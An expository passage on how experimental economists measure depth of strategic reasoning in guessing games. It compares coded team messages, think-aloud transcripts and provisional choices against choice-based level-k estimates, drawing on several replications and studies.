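In the first stage, the coders record her starting point of 50 as the level-0 belief. Taking two thirds of 50 is one step. Her wish to go lower might mean that she expects other teams to arrive at 33 as well, but she doesn't say so, so the lower bound on her level of reasoning is 1.

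In the second stage, the coders learn that she suggested 23. This is close to 22, the level-2 number when reasoning starts at 50, so "a bit lower" could well be a loose description of a second step, and the upper bound is 2. If she had suggested 32 with the same message, the coders would have had little reason to suspect a second step, and the upper bound would probably have been 1.

The upper bound therefore depends partly on the choice, so some of the agreement between upper bounds and choice-based levels comes from the coding itself. The lower bound is a better candidate for a separate measure, but it isn't always independent of the choice either, because many players mention their number in the message.

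Ines's pair of bounds, 1 and 2, was the most common in the replication. The table shows how many of the 72 subjects received each pair in the game with $p = 2/3$.

| Lower bound | Upper 0 | Upper 1 | Upper 2 | Upper 3 | Upper 4 | No upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| No lower bound | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

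Only 28 subjects have a single level: 11 at level 0, 10 at level 1 and 7 at level 2. Another 27 have a range, usually of two neighbouring levels. Sixteen lack at least one bound because the message gave too little evidence or the coders could not agree. The remaining subject has a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 0, which is impossible by definition. The coders presumably changed their minds about the message after they saw the number.

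Among the 56 subjects with both bounds on the level of reasoning, the average lower bound is about 1.1 and the average upper bound about 1.6, so a difference of half a level between two groups could disappear if the coders read one group's messages a little more generously. Twelve subjects might have taken three or more steps of reasoning, but no message in this game clearly contains three.

The original coders settled on a single level more often than the coders in the replication. In Penczynski's account of the 2014 data, the two bounds coincide for 50 of 84 subjects (60 percent), compared with 39 percent in the replication. The original subjects may have written clearer messages, or their coders may have been more willing to commit to one level.

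### The original results and the replication

Burchardi and Penczynski's 84 subjects played at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2008. Wang and colleagues followed the same protocol with students at the University of Virginia and added other games before or after the beauty contest.

| | Original (published 2014) | Replication (August 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | 84 | 72 |
| Mean suggested number | 43.93 | 36.56 |
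| Mean final number | 39.73 | 31.36 |
| Messages with a level-0 belief | 36 | 35 |
| Mean level-0 belief | 55.28 | 57.57 |
| Standard deviation of these beliefs | 12.33 | 21.31 |
| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 21 | 13 |
| Subjects with both bounds at 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Mean number suggested by these subjects | 62.35 | 49.82 |

The suggested numbers in the replication are about seven points lower on average, and the difference is statistically significant. From the choices alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the new subjects reasoned further or started from a lower level-0 belief. The messages make a lower starting belief unlikely, because the mean level-0 belief is slightly higher in the replication and the two distributions don't differ significantly.

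Part of the gap arises because the replication had a smaller share of level-0 players, and those players suggested lower numbers. Without the subjects identified as level 0, the average suggested number is about 39 in the original and 34 in the replication, so roughly five of the seven points remain. Deeper reasoning may explain some of the rest. The lower bound on a subject's level of reasoning was 2 or more for 12 of the 84 original subjects and 16 of the 72 new ones, though different coders assigned the bounds in the two studies.

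Wang and colleagues attribute the lower numbers to differences between the groups of students. Their subjects' average is almost the same as the 36.73 that Nagel found in her first round with $p = 2/3$, so the original experiment may be the unusual one. Half of the new subjects had also just played three versions of the 11–20 game, which may have put them in the habit of thinking one step ahead of an opponent.

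The replication also repeated a comparison between what strategic players expect level-0 players to do and what level-0 players actually do. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the beauty contest, in their own data or in the original, although they did find one in a reordered 11–20 game. But the beauty contest comparison had only 11 level-0 subjects, whose suggestions had a standard deviation of 25, so it could detect only a large difference. Level-0 players also averaged seven points above the mean belief in the original but eight points below it in the replication. The data are compatible with accurate beliefs about level-0 players, but don't establish that those beliefs are accurate.

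### Do players start from 50?

Burchardi and Penczynski state in their abstract that level-0 beliefs are not significantly different from 50. Wang and colleagues report that the mean of the same 36 beliefs is significantly above 50, with a p-value of 0.015. The summary figures support the second statement. A standard deviation of 12.33 across 36 beliefs gives a standard error of

$$\frac{12.33}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 2.06,$$

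so the mean of 55.28 is about 2.6 standard errors above 50. If the true mean were 50, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 15 times in 1,000, in line with the reported p-value.

But 21 of the 36 beliefs were exactly 50, as was the median, and the other beliefs raised the mean. A test that compares the median with 50, or that gives little weight to how far the other beliefs are from 50, could easily find no significant difference. The two statements most likely come from different tests, in which case they are compatible.

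Wang and colleagues report that Burchardi and Penczynski explain the higher mean by saying that the fraction 2/3 stands out to players and draws their beliefs upwards. The replication's game with $p = 1/3$ offers a rough test. If 2/3 pulls beliefs towards 67, then 1/3 should pull them towards 33, but the mean belief in that game was 54.27. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because beliefs varied widely and the subjects had already played with $p = 2/3$.

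The spread of players' starting beliefs matters more than the mean for assigning levels. A researcher who assumes a start at 50 still assigns the right level to a strategic player whose true start lies between 41.7 and 62.5. At the upper limit, a level-1 player picks 41.7, halfway between the 50 and 33.3 that the researcher expects from levels 0 and 1. The same limits apply at higher levels, because each further step multiplies every number by two thirds. The beliefs in the replication have a standard deviation of 21, so assuming a start at 50 can easily give the wrong level for a particular player, even when the mean is near 50.

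### How many players are non-strategic?

Burchardi and Penczynski also estimate that around one third of their participants played non-strategically. Yet only 17 of the 84, or one fifth, can be identified as level 0 from their messages. That count requires both bounds to be 0, so it leaves out everyone whose message was unclear.

If the six people who sent empty messages count as level 0, as they do in Penczynski's analysis, 41 of the 84 subjects had a lower bound of 0. For 24 of these, the coders either could not rule out a higher level or had too little information to judge. If the coders' bounds are right, the number of level-0 players could be anywhere from 17 to 41. One third of the subjects would be 28, which falls within this range. The count of 17 includes none of the unclear cases, but an estimate for the whole group has to count some of them as level 0.

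The same convention affects the replication's count of 11 level-0 subjects. The count excludes three others who received an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound, although the upper bound alone should put them at level 0, since no level is lower.

### Persuasive messages and private reasons

A player writes the message to persuade a teammate, so may give a better argument than the one that produced the number. Suppose Ines picks 33 because it is her lucky number, realises that this won't convince anyone, and writes "two thirds of 50" instead. The coders would assign a lower bound of 1, although she took no steps of reasoning to reach the number. Using bounds helps coders avoid reading too much into a text, but it doesn't correct for arguments made up after the choice.

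In Penczynski's persuasion study, deeper arguments were more persuasive. He compared the lower bounds of the two messages in each team and recorded whether players moved towards their teammate's number. Among players who received a deeper message than they had sent, 22 also received a lower number than their own, and 19 of them lowered theirs. Among players who received a shallower message, 22 received a higher number, but only nine of them raised theirs, mostly by a small amount. A general wish to agree with one's teammate would not produce this asymmetry.

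He found a similar pattern in a game where one team hides a treasure in one of four places and another looks for it. When teammates had suggested different places, 15 of 35 players adopted a suggestion that came with a deeper message, and 3 of 35 adopted one that came with a shallower message.

Penczynski uses these results to defend the method. Teammates change their numbers in response to messages that coders place at higher levels, so their responses provide a check on the coding beyond the agreement he found among eight coders. This is good evidence that the levels correspond to something in the texts. It is much weaker evidence that the writers reached their numbers in the way they described, because a teammate can find an invented argument as convincing as the one the writer actually used. Penczynski also leaves open whether the recipients understood the deeper arguments or deferred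 to them because they sounded elaborate.

His result even gives the objection some support, since a player who expects clever arguments to work has a motive to supply one. But the shared prize limits how far Ines's number can differ from the one her argument supports, because she earns money only if the number wins. If she thinks of a good strategic argument for a different number while writing, she can still change her suggestion before she sends it.

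Many players also made no attempt to appear strategic. One player, who had as much reason as anyone to write a persuasive argument, suggested 77 and told the teammate that the decision was "not based on any logic". The teammate had suggested 23, explaining that other people would probably choose fairly small numbers, and the first player then switched to 27. The 17 subjects whom the coders placed firmly at level 0 likewise gave no strategic argument, although such an argument would probably have been more convincing.

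The suggested numbers offer another check. Penczynski worked backwards from each player's suggested number $a$ and lower bound $k$ to estimate the level-0 belief:

$$\hat b = a\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^k.$$

The estimates average 53.45, close to the average of the beliefs that coders found in the messages. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. For the 41 subjects with a lower bound of 0, the formula returns the number they suggested. Also, a player who invents an argument after choosing a number will normally invent one that fits it, so a successful check can't distinguish an honest account from an invented one.

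The messages are more reliable as evidence of how many steps of reasoning someone can follow than of how they chose their number. Someone who writes a correct two-step argument without having memorised it can probably follow two steps, even if they chose their number on a hunch.

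## A reordered 11–20 game where messages and choices disagree

A wrong assumption about where players start reasoning usually shifts the level estimated from a player's choice by about one step in the beauty contest, but in one version of the 11–20 game it can cause a level-1 player to be classified as level 9.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, put the numbers 11 to 20 into ten boxes in a row. A player receives the number in the chosen box, plus 20 points if that box is just left of the opponent's box. If the numbers rise from left to right, this is the ordinary game, because 19 is just left of 20. In the version they call Extreme, 20 stays at the right end but the other numbers fall from left to right: 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20.

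The box to the left of 20 now holds 11. A level-1 player who expects the opponent to pick 20 should pick 11, which pays 11 + 20 = 31. The best reply to 11 is 12, which pays 32, and the best reply to 12 is 13, which pays 33. The chain continues leftwards until it reaches 19 at level 9. There is no box to the left of 19, so the best reply to it is 20.

If players start from 20 and reason a fixed number of steps, reordering the numbers shouldn't change which position they choose. Goeree and colleagues had 72 students in Zurich play the ordinary version, the Extreme version and one in between. In the ordinary version, 77 percent of choices were at levels 1 to 3. In the Extreme version, choices clustered on 19 and 20, at opposite ends of the row. On the usual scale, many students would have gone from a few steps of reasoning to nine within one session.

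The students seem to have considered what they would give up by undercutting. Another 72 students played an Extreme version with the numbers 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. In this version, undercutting an opponent at 10 pays only 1 + 8 = 9, less than the 10 guaranteed by choosing 10. The top number made up 46 percent of choices, compared with 27 percent in the version with 11 to 20.

### What the players wrote

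Wang and colleagues had their 72 students play the same three versions, using the message procedure from the beauty contest. In the Extreme version, 47 chose 19 or 20, and the distribution of choices did not differ significantly from the one in Zurich. The table shows the levels coders assigned from the messages.

| Text-based level | Extreme (played first) | In-between version (second) | Ordinary (third) |
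| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both bounds 0 | 31 | 19 | 13 |
| Both bounds 1 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Both bounds 2 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Both bounds 3 or 4 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Bounds differ | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| At least one bound missing | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The coders placed nobody above level 2 in the Extreme version, even at the upper bound. A researcher who saw only the choices would have put everyone who picked 19 at level 9. The same coders found 11 clear cases of level 3 or 4 in the ordinary version, so they were willing to assign higher levels when a message supported them. Practice may explain part of the difference between versions, since every subject played the Extreme version first.

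The messages also explain why the two ends of the row were popular. Of the 47 subjects who chose 19 or 20, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff, as in the coding instructions' example, "let's just take 20 and lock in the points". Seven wanted to stop the other team from winning the bonus, which can't be won against the leftmost box, and four mentioned both reasons.

Arad and Rubinstein had found the same reason for choosing 20 in the ordinary game. A typical explanation was that the chance of winning the bonus was low, so it was better to take the largest certain sum. But only 6 percent of their subjects chose 20. A player who tries to undercut 20 gives up one shekel in the ordinary game but nine points in the Extreme version, so the safe option looks much better there.

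### How 19 can be level 1

Write $p_x$ for the probability that the opponent picks $x$. In the Extreme version, the expected payoffs from the three most important choices are

$$u(20)=20,\qquad u(19)=19+20\,p_{18},\qquad u(11)=11+20\,p_{20}.$$

Picking 11 is better than picking 20 only if more than 45 percent of opponents pick 20. Picking 19 is better than picking 20 if more than 5 percent pick 18.

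Arad and Rubinstein point out that in the ordinary game, 19 is the best reply to any belief in which 20 is the most likely request. This is not true of 11 in the Extreme version. If an opponent picks 20 with a probability of 40 percent, 20 may be the most likely request, but 11 pays only 19 on average, less than the 20 a player is certain to get by requesting 20.

The best reply to an opponent who picks at random is 19, as in the ordinary game. Gill and Rosokha describe random level-0 play as a common assumption in the literature. A choice of 19 is therefore level 9 under one standard starting point, 20, and level 1 under the other, random play.

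The messages let Wang and colleagues replace both assumptions with the choices of the 31 subjects whom the coders had placed firmly at level 0. Only 12 of them (39 percent) suggested 20. Eight suggested 19, and the rest suggested numbers from 12 to 18. Against them, 11 pays $11+20\times 12/31 \approx 18.7$ on average, so undercutting 20 is a bad idea. Wang and colleagues report that 19 is the best reply to this distribution. This requires at least two of the 31 to have suggested 18, because the expected payoff from 19 is $19+20\times 2/31\approx 20.3$ if two did but only 19.6 if one did.

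With 19 at level 1, the best reply to it is 20, so 20 becomes level 2 and 11 becomes level 3.

| Box, from left to right | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level if level-0 players pick 20 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Level from observed level-0 play | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

This makes the choices look much more like those in other experiments. But strategic players respond to their beliefs about level-0 players, and in this game those beliefs didn't match what level-0 players did. The coders found such a belief in 21 messages, 13 of which named only 20. On average, the beliefs put 70 percent of the weight on 20, while 39 percent of level-0 players suggested it. Wang and colleagues found this difference between beliefs and choices statistically significant.

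The next table gives the expected payoff of each choice under the four possible starting points.

| Choice | Opponent picks 20 | Opponent picks at random | Observed level-0 play | Average stated level-0 belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 19 | 21 | at least 20.3 | 21.1 |
| 11 | 31 | 13 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Best of the three | 11 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

A player who held the average stated belief should pick 11 after one step of reasoning, so a choice of 19 would still be level 9. But individual beliefs varied, and a player who expected an opponent to pick 18 should pick 19 after one step, making it a level 1 choice. Wang and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim about the beliefs than about the observed play. They say only that choices of 19 and 20 can fit reasoning below level 3, depending on where a player starts.

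Level-0 subjects made 20 of the 47 choices of 19 or 20. Their choices have a simpler explanation, which requires no chain of best responses.

### Noise that players expect

Goeree and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. Choosing 19 gives up only one point compared with 20 and wins 20 points if the opponent picks 18, so someone who thinks others are unpredictable may find it worth trying. The explanation uses the noisy introspection model, in which players make mistakes and also expect others to make them, at every step of the reasoning. Goeree and Holt (2004), in *A Model of Noisy Introspection*, had fitted this model to data from 37 one-shot games.

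In the version that Goeree and colleagues applied to the boxes, a level-0 player picks at random. A player at a higher level chooses box $a$ with probability

$$\phi_a(q)=\frac{\exp\!\left(\pi(a,q)/\mu\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\!\left(\pi(b,q)/\mu\right)},$$

where $q$ is the predicted behaviour of players one level below, $\pi(a,q)$ is the expected payoff and $\mu$ is the amount of noise. With $\mu=0$, players always choose the best reply, as in the standard level-k model with random level-0 play. As $\mu$ increases, choices spread out, but expensive mistakes remain rarer than cheap ones.

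With the amount of noise estimated from the ordinary game ($\mu=1.862$), a level-1 player in the Extreme version picks 19 about 34 percent of the time, and 18 and 20 about 20 percent each. A level-2 player expects these choices. Since a fifth of level-1 players pick 18, choosing 19 pays about 22.9 on average, and the level-2 player picks it about 62 percent of the time. So 19 is the most common choice at both levels, without anyone reasoning nine steps ahead.

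Goeree and colleagues fitted the noisy introspection model to the ordinary game and used it to predict choices in the five other games, including the three with the numbers 1 to 10. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect match to the choice frequencies scores 100 percent, noisy introspection scored 81.3 percent. Four versions of the level-k model scored between 16.9 and 60.1 percent. Two of these started from random level-0 play, which makes 19 a level-1 choice in the Extreme version of the game, but they scored only 39.4 and 48.5 percent. Changing the starting point is therefore not enough to explain the results across all the games, although nobody has run the same test with the level-0 choices that Wang and colleagues observed.

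The test is weaker evidence about depth of reasoning. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which everyone makes mistakes and correctly anticipates everyone else's, scored 79.4 percent even though it has no levels. Noisy introspection did better at predicting how often individuals repeated their choices. When subjects played the same game three times without feedback, only 27 percent made the same choice every time, and 26 percent made three different choices. A level assigned from any one of those choices would therefore be unreliable.

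Goeree and colleagues also asked subjects to guess how many of the 23 other people in the session would choose each box. In the games with 11 to 20, subjects spread the others over three to seven boxes in 87 percent of the answers, and never put everybody in one. This fits players who expect noise, but also players who expect others to reason to different depths, since the question was about a whole group.

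Noisy introspection predicts how often people choose each box, but some of its predictions are poor. Using the estimates from the ordinary game, it predicts that about 38 percent of choices in the Extreme version will be 19 and about 16 percent will be 20, but 27 percent were 20. The formula contains no preference for a guaranteed payoff, and the messages suggest that many players had one. Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, found that the model readily accounted for about half of individual observations in a class of simple discoordination games, in which players try not to match each other. Neither it nor any other popular model predicted the most common overall pattern.

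Unlike the choice frequencies, the messages give some indication of who reasoned strategically and why a player liked a particular box. But the two explanations can describe the same reasoning under different labels. Suppose Ines writes, "19 is nearly as good as 20, and we might get lucky with the bonus." She predicts no particular choice by the other team, so a coder could reasonably place her at level 0. Under noisy introspection, the same thought is a sensible response to an unpredictable opponent, which makes it at least level 1.

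This ambiguity also affects the new classification of 19 as a level-1 choice, which depends on how coders interpret a handful of short messages. If all eight level-0 subjects who suggested 19 were reasoning like Ines, they should not be part of the level-0 distribution. Without them, 12 of the remaining 23 subjects suggested 20. A choice of 11 would then pay about 21.4, and 19 would be better only if at least three of the 23 had suggested 18.

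### Levels across two games

Earlier experiments estimated levels from choices and found that a person's level often changed between games. Wrong assumptions about level 0 could explain some of that instability. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing each subject's results in the beauty contest and the Extreme 11–20 game. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if subjects rank in the same order in both games and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

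| Measure of depth | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested choices | −0.020 | 0.867 |
| Lower bounds from messages | 0.257 | 0.096 |
| Upper bounds from messages | 0.274 | 0.055 |

The choices show no relation between the two games, while the messages show a weak positive one. Wang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and neither message result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The two bounds also come from the same messages, so they do not independently confirm each other.

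The correlation for choices includes all 72 subjects. The correlations for messages include only subjects with the relevant bound in both games, which, judging by their p-values, means about 43 for the lower bound and 50 for the upper. With so few subjects, the approximate 95 percent intervals are wide, from −0.25 to 0.21 for choices and from −0.05 to 0.52 for lower bounds. A true correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with both.

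The subjects who dropped out may also differ from the rest. If people with confused messages reason less consistently, leaving them out would raise the correlation. It would be fairer to calculate the correlation of choices for the same 43 or 50 people.

Even among the remaining subjects, the correlation could partly reflect how much people write. Someone who explains every step will tend to get a higher lower bound in both games than someone who reasons equally far but writes only a few words. The coders' memory of who wrote what cannot explain the correlation, because different pairs of coders handled the two games.

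This comparison put choices at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues treated boxes further to the left as deeper reasoning, so a subject who picked 19 for safety counted as one of the deepest reasoners. Choices might do better in a game with a more sensible scale. However, Li and Rong (2018) used the ordinary order in *Choices in the 11–20 Game* and also found that depth in that game did not predict depth in the beauty contest (estimate −0.02, standard error 0.11, 92 subjects). Highly risk-averse subjects were more likely to show low depth in the 11–20 game but not in the beauty contest, so attitudes to risk may hide some consistency in how people reason.

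People may also change levels because they expect different opponents in different games. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility and cite an experiment by Chen, Fong and Lin, in which levels were more stable across games when subjects faced robot players of known levels. Measuring levels from messages would not remove this source of instability, since a player can honestly describe two steps of reasoning in one game and one in another. Even if the correlation of 0.274 is accurate, a subject's rank in one game accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in ranks in the other.

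## Thinking aloud in a guessing game

A player who writes to a teammate is arguing for a number, and may leave out the thought that led to it if a better argument is available. Güss (2018), in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, defines thinking aloud as putting thoughts into words while performing a task. A player who thinks aloud has no teammate to persuade and reports whatever comes to mind, including ideas that lead nowhere.

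Suppose Ines thinks aloud in a beauty contest with p = 2/3:

"If people say 50, that's 33. But they'll all work that out, so 22? No, I don't think they will. I'll stay at 33."

She might have written only the first sentence in a message to a teammate. The full transcript is also evidence of her capacity, because it includes a second step that she chose not to act on.

A researcher can use such a transcript only if reporting the thoughts does not change the choice and the report describes the thoughts that led to that choice. An experiment can establish the first condition without establishing the second.

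### Capra's experiment

The economist Monica Capra tried the think-aloud method on Nagel's guessing game in 2019. Her subjects wrote down their thoughts while they decided on a number. She gave them an incentive to write because pilot sessions had convinced her that students at her university needed one. Control groups played without reporting their thoughts.

Coders then classified the transcripts. Some contained recognisable game-theoretic reasoning, and players differed in how they worked down from high numbers. The coders disagreed mostly about players who seemed to take more than two steps, and Capra settled these cases by majority vote. Levels inferred from text are therefore least certain for the deepest reasoners, for whom the coders of team messages also had the most trouble finding clear evidence.

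Cooper, Krajbich and Noussair (2019), in *Choice-Process Data in Experimental Economics*, report that the distribution of choices was virtually identical whether or not people wrote down their thoughts. If writing had made people reason a step further, they should have chosen lower numbers. The matching distributions are evidence against a general shift towards deeper reasoning, though some individuals could have chosen higher numbers while others chose lower ones.

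Capra also found that when the transcripts differed in content between populations, the choices differed as expected from the transcripts. Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign that the transcripts reflect real thought processes and not just a wish to please the experimenter. The pattern does make empty or random writing unlikely. However, a group that is better at strategic reasoning would probably choose lower numbers and justify them better afterwards, so the same pattern could appear if some players wrote their reasons after choosing.

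### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

The case for thinking aloud rests on a theory that Ericsson and Simon first published in 1980. In this theory, people who think aloud say what is already in their short-term memory, which may slow them down but should not change the sequence of their thoughts. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) contrasts this with describing or explaining one's thinking. People who have to give reasons may need to retrieve or construct information they had not used in the task so far, and this can change what they do next.

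Under this theory, the wording of the instruction matters a great deal. If Ines is asked to "say whatever you are thinking", she has to report the contents of her short-term memory, but if she is asked to "explain why you chose 33", she has to give a reason, which she may need to work out. The team messages in the beauty contest are closer to explanations because team members have to justify a suggestion. Capra asked people to report their thoughts, though an incentive to write could encourage them to produce tidier reasoning than they would have had in their heads.

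*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports two studies that tested thinking aloud, with 201 participants in total. Participants answered questions designed to suggest a wrong answer. One question of this kind asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer that comes to mind is first, but the correct answer is second. Participants who thought aloud did about as well as a control group. Their transcripts showed reflection behind most correct answers but not behind most of the tempting wrong ones. Some people reflected and still gave the tempting answer, while others reached the correct one without reflecting, just as a player in the guessing game can choose 33 without any strategic reasoning.

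*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known case against trusting the reasons people give. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about what makes a person choose something, rather than observing those causes.

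These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of report. The shoppers gave retrospective reports, explaining a choice they had already made. Ericsson and Simon defend concurrent reports, in which people only say what they are thinking as they do the task. A shopper who had thought aloud would probably not have mentioned position either, since it never entered her thoughts, so her transcript could have been accurate and still have omitted the cause of her choice.

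For a guessing game, this suggests that a concurrent transcript should be better evidence of how many steps a player took than of where they started. Most people will be aware of multiplying 50 by two thirds, but they may not know why they thought of 50, and they might have started elsewhere if they had seen a different number that morning.

Direct comparisons mostly favour concurrent reports. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people said more when they reported during a decision, and revealed more about the steps between first seeing the problem and making the final choice. Retrospective reports contained more statements about the final choice. A player's account after the game may therefore be a reasonable source for why 33 finally seemed better than 22, but it may not show reliably how many steps came before. An explanation that a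 language model writes after settling on an answer is also retrospective.

### Whether giving reasons changes the choice

Thinking aloud can change how people perform a task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested it on four different tasks. It changed people's accuracy in two of them, simple addition and a choice between two gambles, and generally made them slower. When people reported their thoughts after the task instead, they forgot a substantial part of what they had thought or made things up in all four tasks.

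The two affected tasks are worryingly similar to a beauty contest, in which players do a small calculation and then bet on an uncertain outcome. Russo and colleagues therefore give a good reason to include a silent control group in every new game, as Capra did.

Explanations should be riskier than thinking aloud, according to Ericsson and Simon. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski tested this in 2024 for the team-message method. They randomly assigned 750 students to four versions of an online experiment:

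- 196 decided alone.
- 190 belonged to a two-person team, with the usual random draw between the two members' decisions, but could not communicate.
- 184 also sent their teammate a suggested decision.
- 180 sent a suggested decision and a written message justifying it.

Each version adds one element to the version before it, so comparing the last two isolates the effect of writing down reasons. This comparison uses only decisions the students made before reading anything from their teammate. In the two tasks with opponents, everyone played against the decisions of students who had decided alone. If the teams had played each other, they might have chosen differently because they expected cleverer opponents.

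The students did three tasks. In the first, they guessed the colours of five cards drawn from a deck of 100, of which 36 were green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Guessing green five times is best, but many people spread their guesses roughly in line with the colours in the deck. In the second, they divided 120 troops among six battlefields and won each battlefield where they had more troops than the opponent. Good players put more than 20 troops on three to five battlefields and give up the other battlefields. The third was an auction in which each of two bidders had a slightly different signal of what an item was worth. Bidders bid less if they think about what winning would reveal about the other bidder's signal.

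The table gives the p-values for the differences between versions.

| Measure | Team vs alone | Suggestion vs alone | Suggestion and message vs alone | Suggestion and message vs suggestion only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of green guesses | 0.741 | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.655 |
| Expected score in the battlefield game | 0.801 | 0.400 | 0.189 | 0.653 |
| Share who reinforced three to five battlefields | 0.836 | 0.916 | 0.171 | 0.277 |
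| Bids in the auction | 0.188 | 0.046 | 0.732 | 0.117 |

Only one difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Students who sent a suggestion without a message bid less in the auction than students who decided alone. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski treat this as an outlier, because the effect disappeared when students sent a message with the suggestion. That seems right, since comparing every pair of versions on all four measures gives 24 tests, and about one in 20 tests will be significant at that level by chance.

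Reading a message had a much clearer effect than writing one. In the card task, students guessed green significantly more often after reading their teammate's message (p = 0.002), whereas a suggestion alone made no significant difference (p = 0.183). The experiment could therefore detect a large change in reasoning.

The comparison could still have missed a small effect. With about 185 people in each group, it would reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between two shares near one half, but would usually miss a difference of five. The battlefield game gives a hint of such an effect. Students who revised their allocation after seeing a bare suggestion reinforced three to five battlefields significantly more often than students who decided alone (p = 0.006), but not significantly more often than students who had just written a message (p = 0.181). Writing a message may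 also have moved students slightly toward this choice.

Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski conclude that researchers can validly infer individual reasoning from team messages. Their data suggest that writing a justification does not change decisions much, at least in their three tasks, none of which is a beauty contest or an 11–20 game. The data do not show that the justifications are accurate. Shoppers in the stocking experiment gave wrong reasons for their choice, even though they were asked only after choosing, when the question could no longer affect it.

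An instruction can also influence players by suggesting a way to think. Cooper and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Zonca, Coricelli and Polonio in which subjects played a series of games, practised several decision rules, including level-2 play, and then played the same games again. Subjects whose eye movements initially looked like level 1 shifted towards level 2 after the practice. If brief exposure to a rule can do this, asking players to write down what they expect the others to do may teach some of them to consider it. An open instruction to report any thoughts avoids this problem, but it can produce transcripts that don't mention the other players.

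### Right choices for wrong reasons

In *Three Very Simple Games and What It Takes to Solve Them*, Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnický (2008) directly compared written reasons with choices in games small enough to have a single correct argument. Two or three players each choose 0 or 1, or in one version 0, 1 or 2. The player closest to half of the average wins a prize, and ties split it. If one of two players picks 0 and the other picks 1, the average is 0.5 and the target is 0.25, so 0 wins. If both pick the same number, they share the prize. Picking 0 is therefore at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others do, so a player doesn't need to predict their choices.

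Each subject played one game once and had to write down the reasoning behind the choice in as much detail as possible. Subjects also stated what they expected the others to choose. Rydval and colleagues deleted the stated choices and beliefs from the answer sheets and gave the sheets to two doctoral students with advanced training in game theory. These examiners independently sorted the reasoning into three classes: wrong or irrelevant reasoning, a correct list of the possible outcomes without the conclusion that 0 is always best, and an explicit explanation of why 0 is always best. They disagreed about only four subjects for the first class and three for the last. Many subjects mentioned their number while explaining it, so the examiners could still see many of the choices.

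About a third of the subjects reasoned correctly, and all of them chose 0. Nearly two thirds gave reasoning that was incompatible with the correct argument, but a quarter of these chose 0 anyway. About half of all subjects therefore chose 0, and roughly one in three of those choices came with faulty reasoning. A researcher who saw only the choices would have concluded that these subjects understood the game.

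The written reasons were still closely related to the choices. Someone picking at random would pick 0 half the time when there are two numbers and a third of the time when there are three. Subjects with faulty reasoning picked it only a quarter of the time, so their mistakes seem to have led them away from the right answer. Most had misunderstood the payoffs. One example in the classification instructions is a player who expects the other to choose 1 and also chooses 1 to split the prize. A hasty coder might count this prediction about the opponent as a step of reasoning, but the best response to 1 is 0, which wins the whole prize.

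The quarter who chose correctly but gave faulty reasons are hard to interpret. Some may have guessed. Others may have seen that a low number was better without being able to say why, in which case their written reasons would understate what they knew.

### Provisional choices

Researchers can also follow a player's thinking without asking the player to put it into words. In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games* (Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman, 2015), 60 students had three minutes to choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and could change it as often as they liked. The computer then picked one second at random, and only the number selected at that second counted. Students won $10 if that number was closer to two thirds of the average guess in an earlier eight-person game than all eight guesses in that game. They therefore had a reason to enter a first guess quickly and to change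 it as soon as they thought of a better one.

Three students who all finished on 33, the usual level-1 number, had taken completely different routes to it.

Agranov and colleagues used players' successive choices to identify those who did not understand the game. A number above 64 can never do better than 64, so they classified anyone who selected one after the first 40 seconds as naive. By this measure, 46.7 percent of the students were naive, although only about 10 percent finished above 64. The naive group's median final choice was 41. With a level-0 belief of 50, the boundary between levels 0 and 1 is 41.7, so at least half of the naive players would have been classified as level 1 or higher based on their final choices alone.

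| | Naive players | Other players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number selected over the three minutes | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Average number of changes | 51.2 | 9.3 |
| Average time of last change | 163 seconds | 97 seconds |

The naive players' average is weak support for the common assumption that level-0 players average 50. The definition selects people who chose high numbers at some point, which pushes the average up, and their final choices averaged only 43.5.

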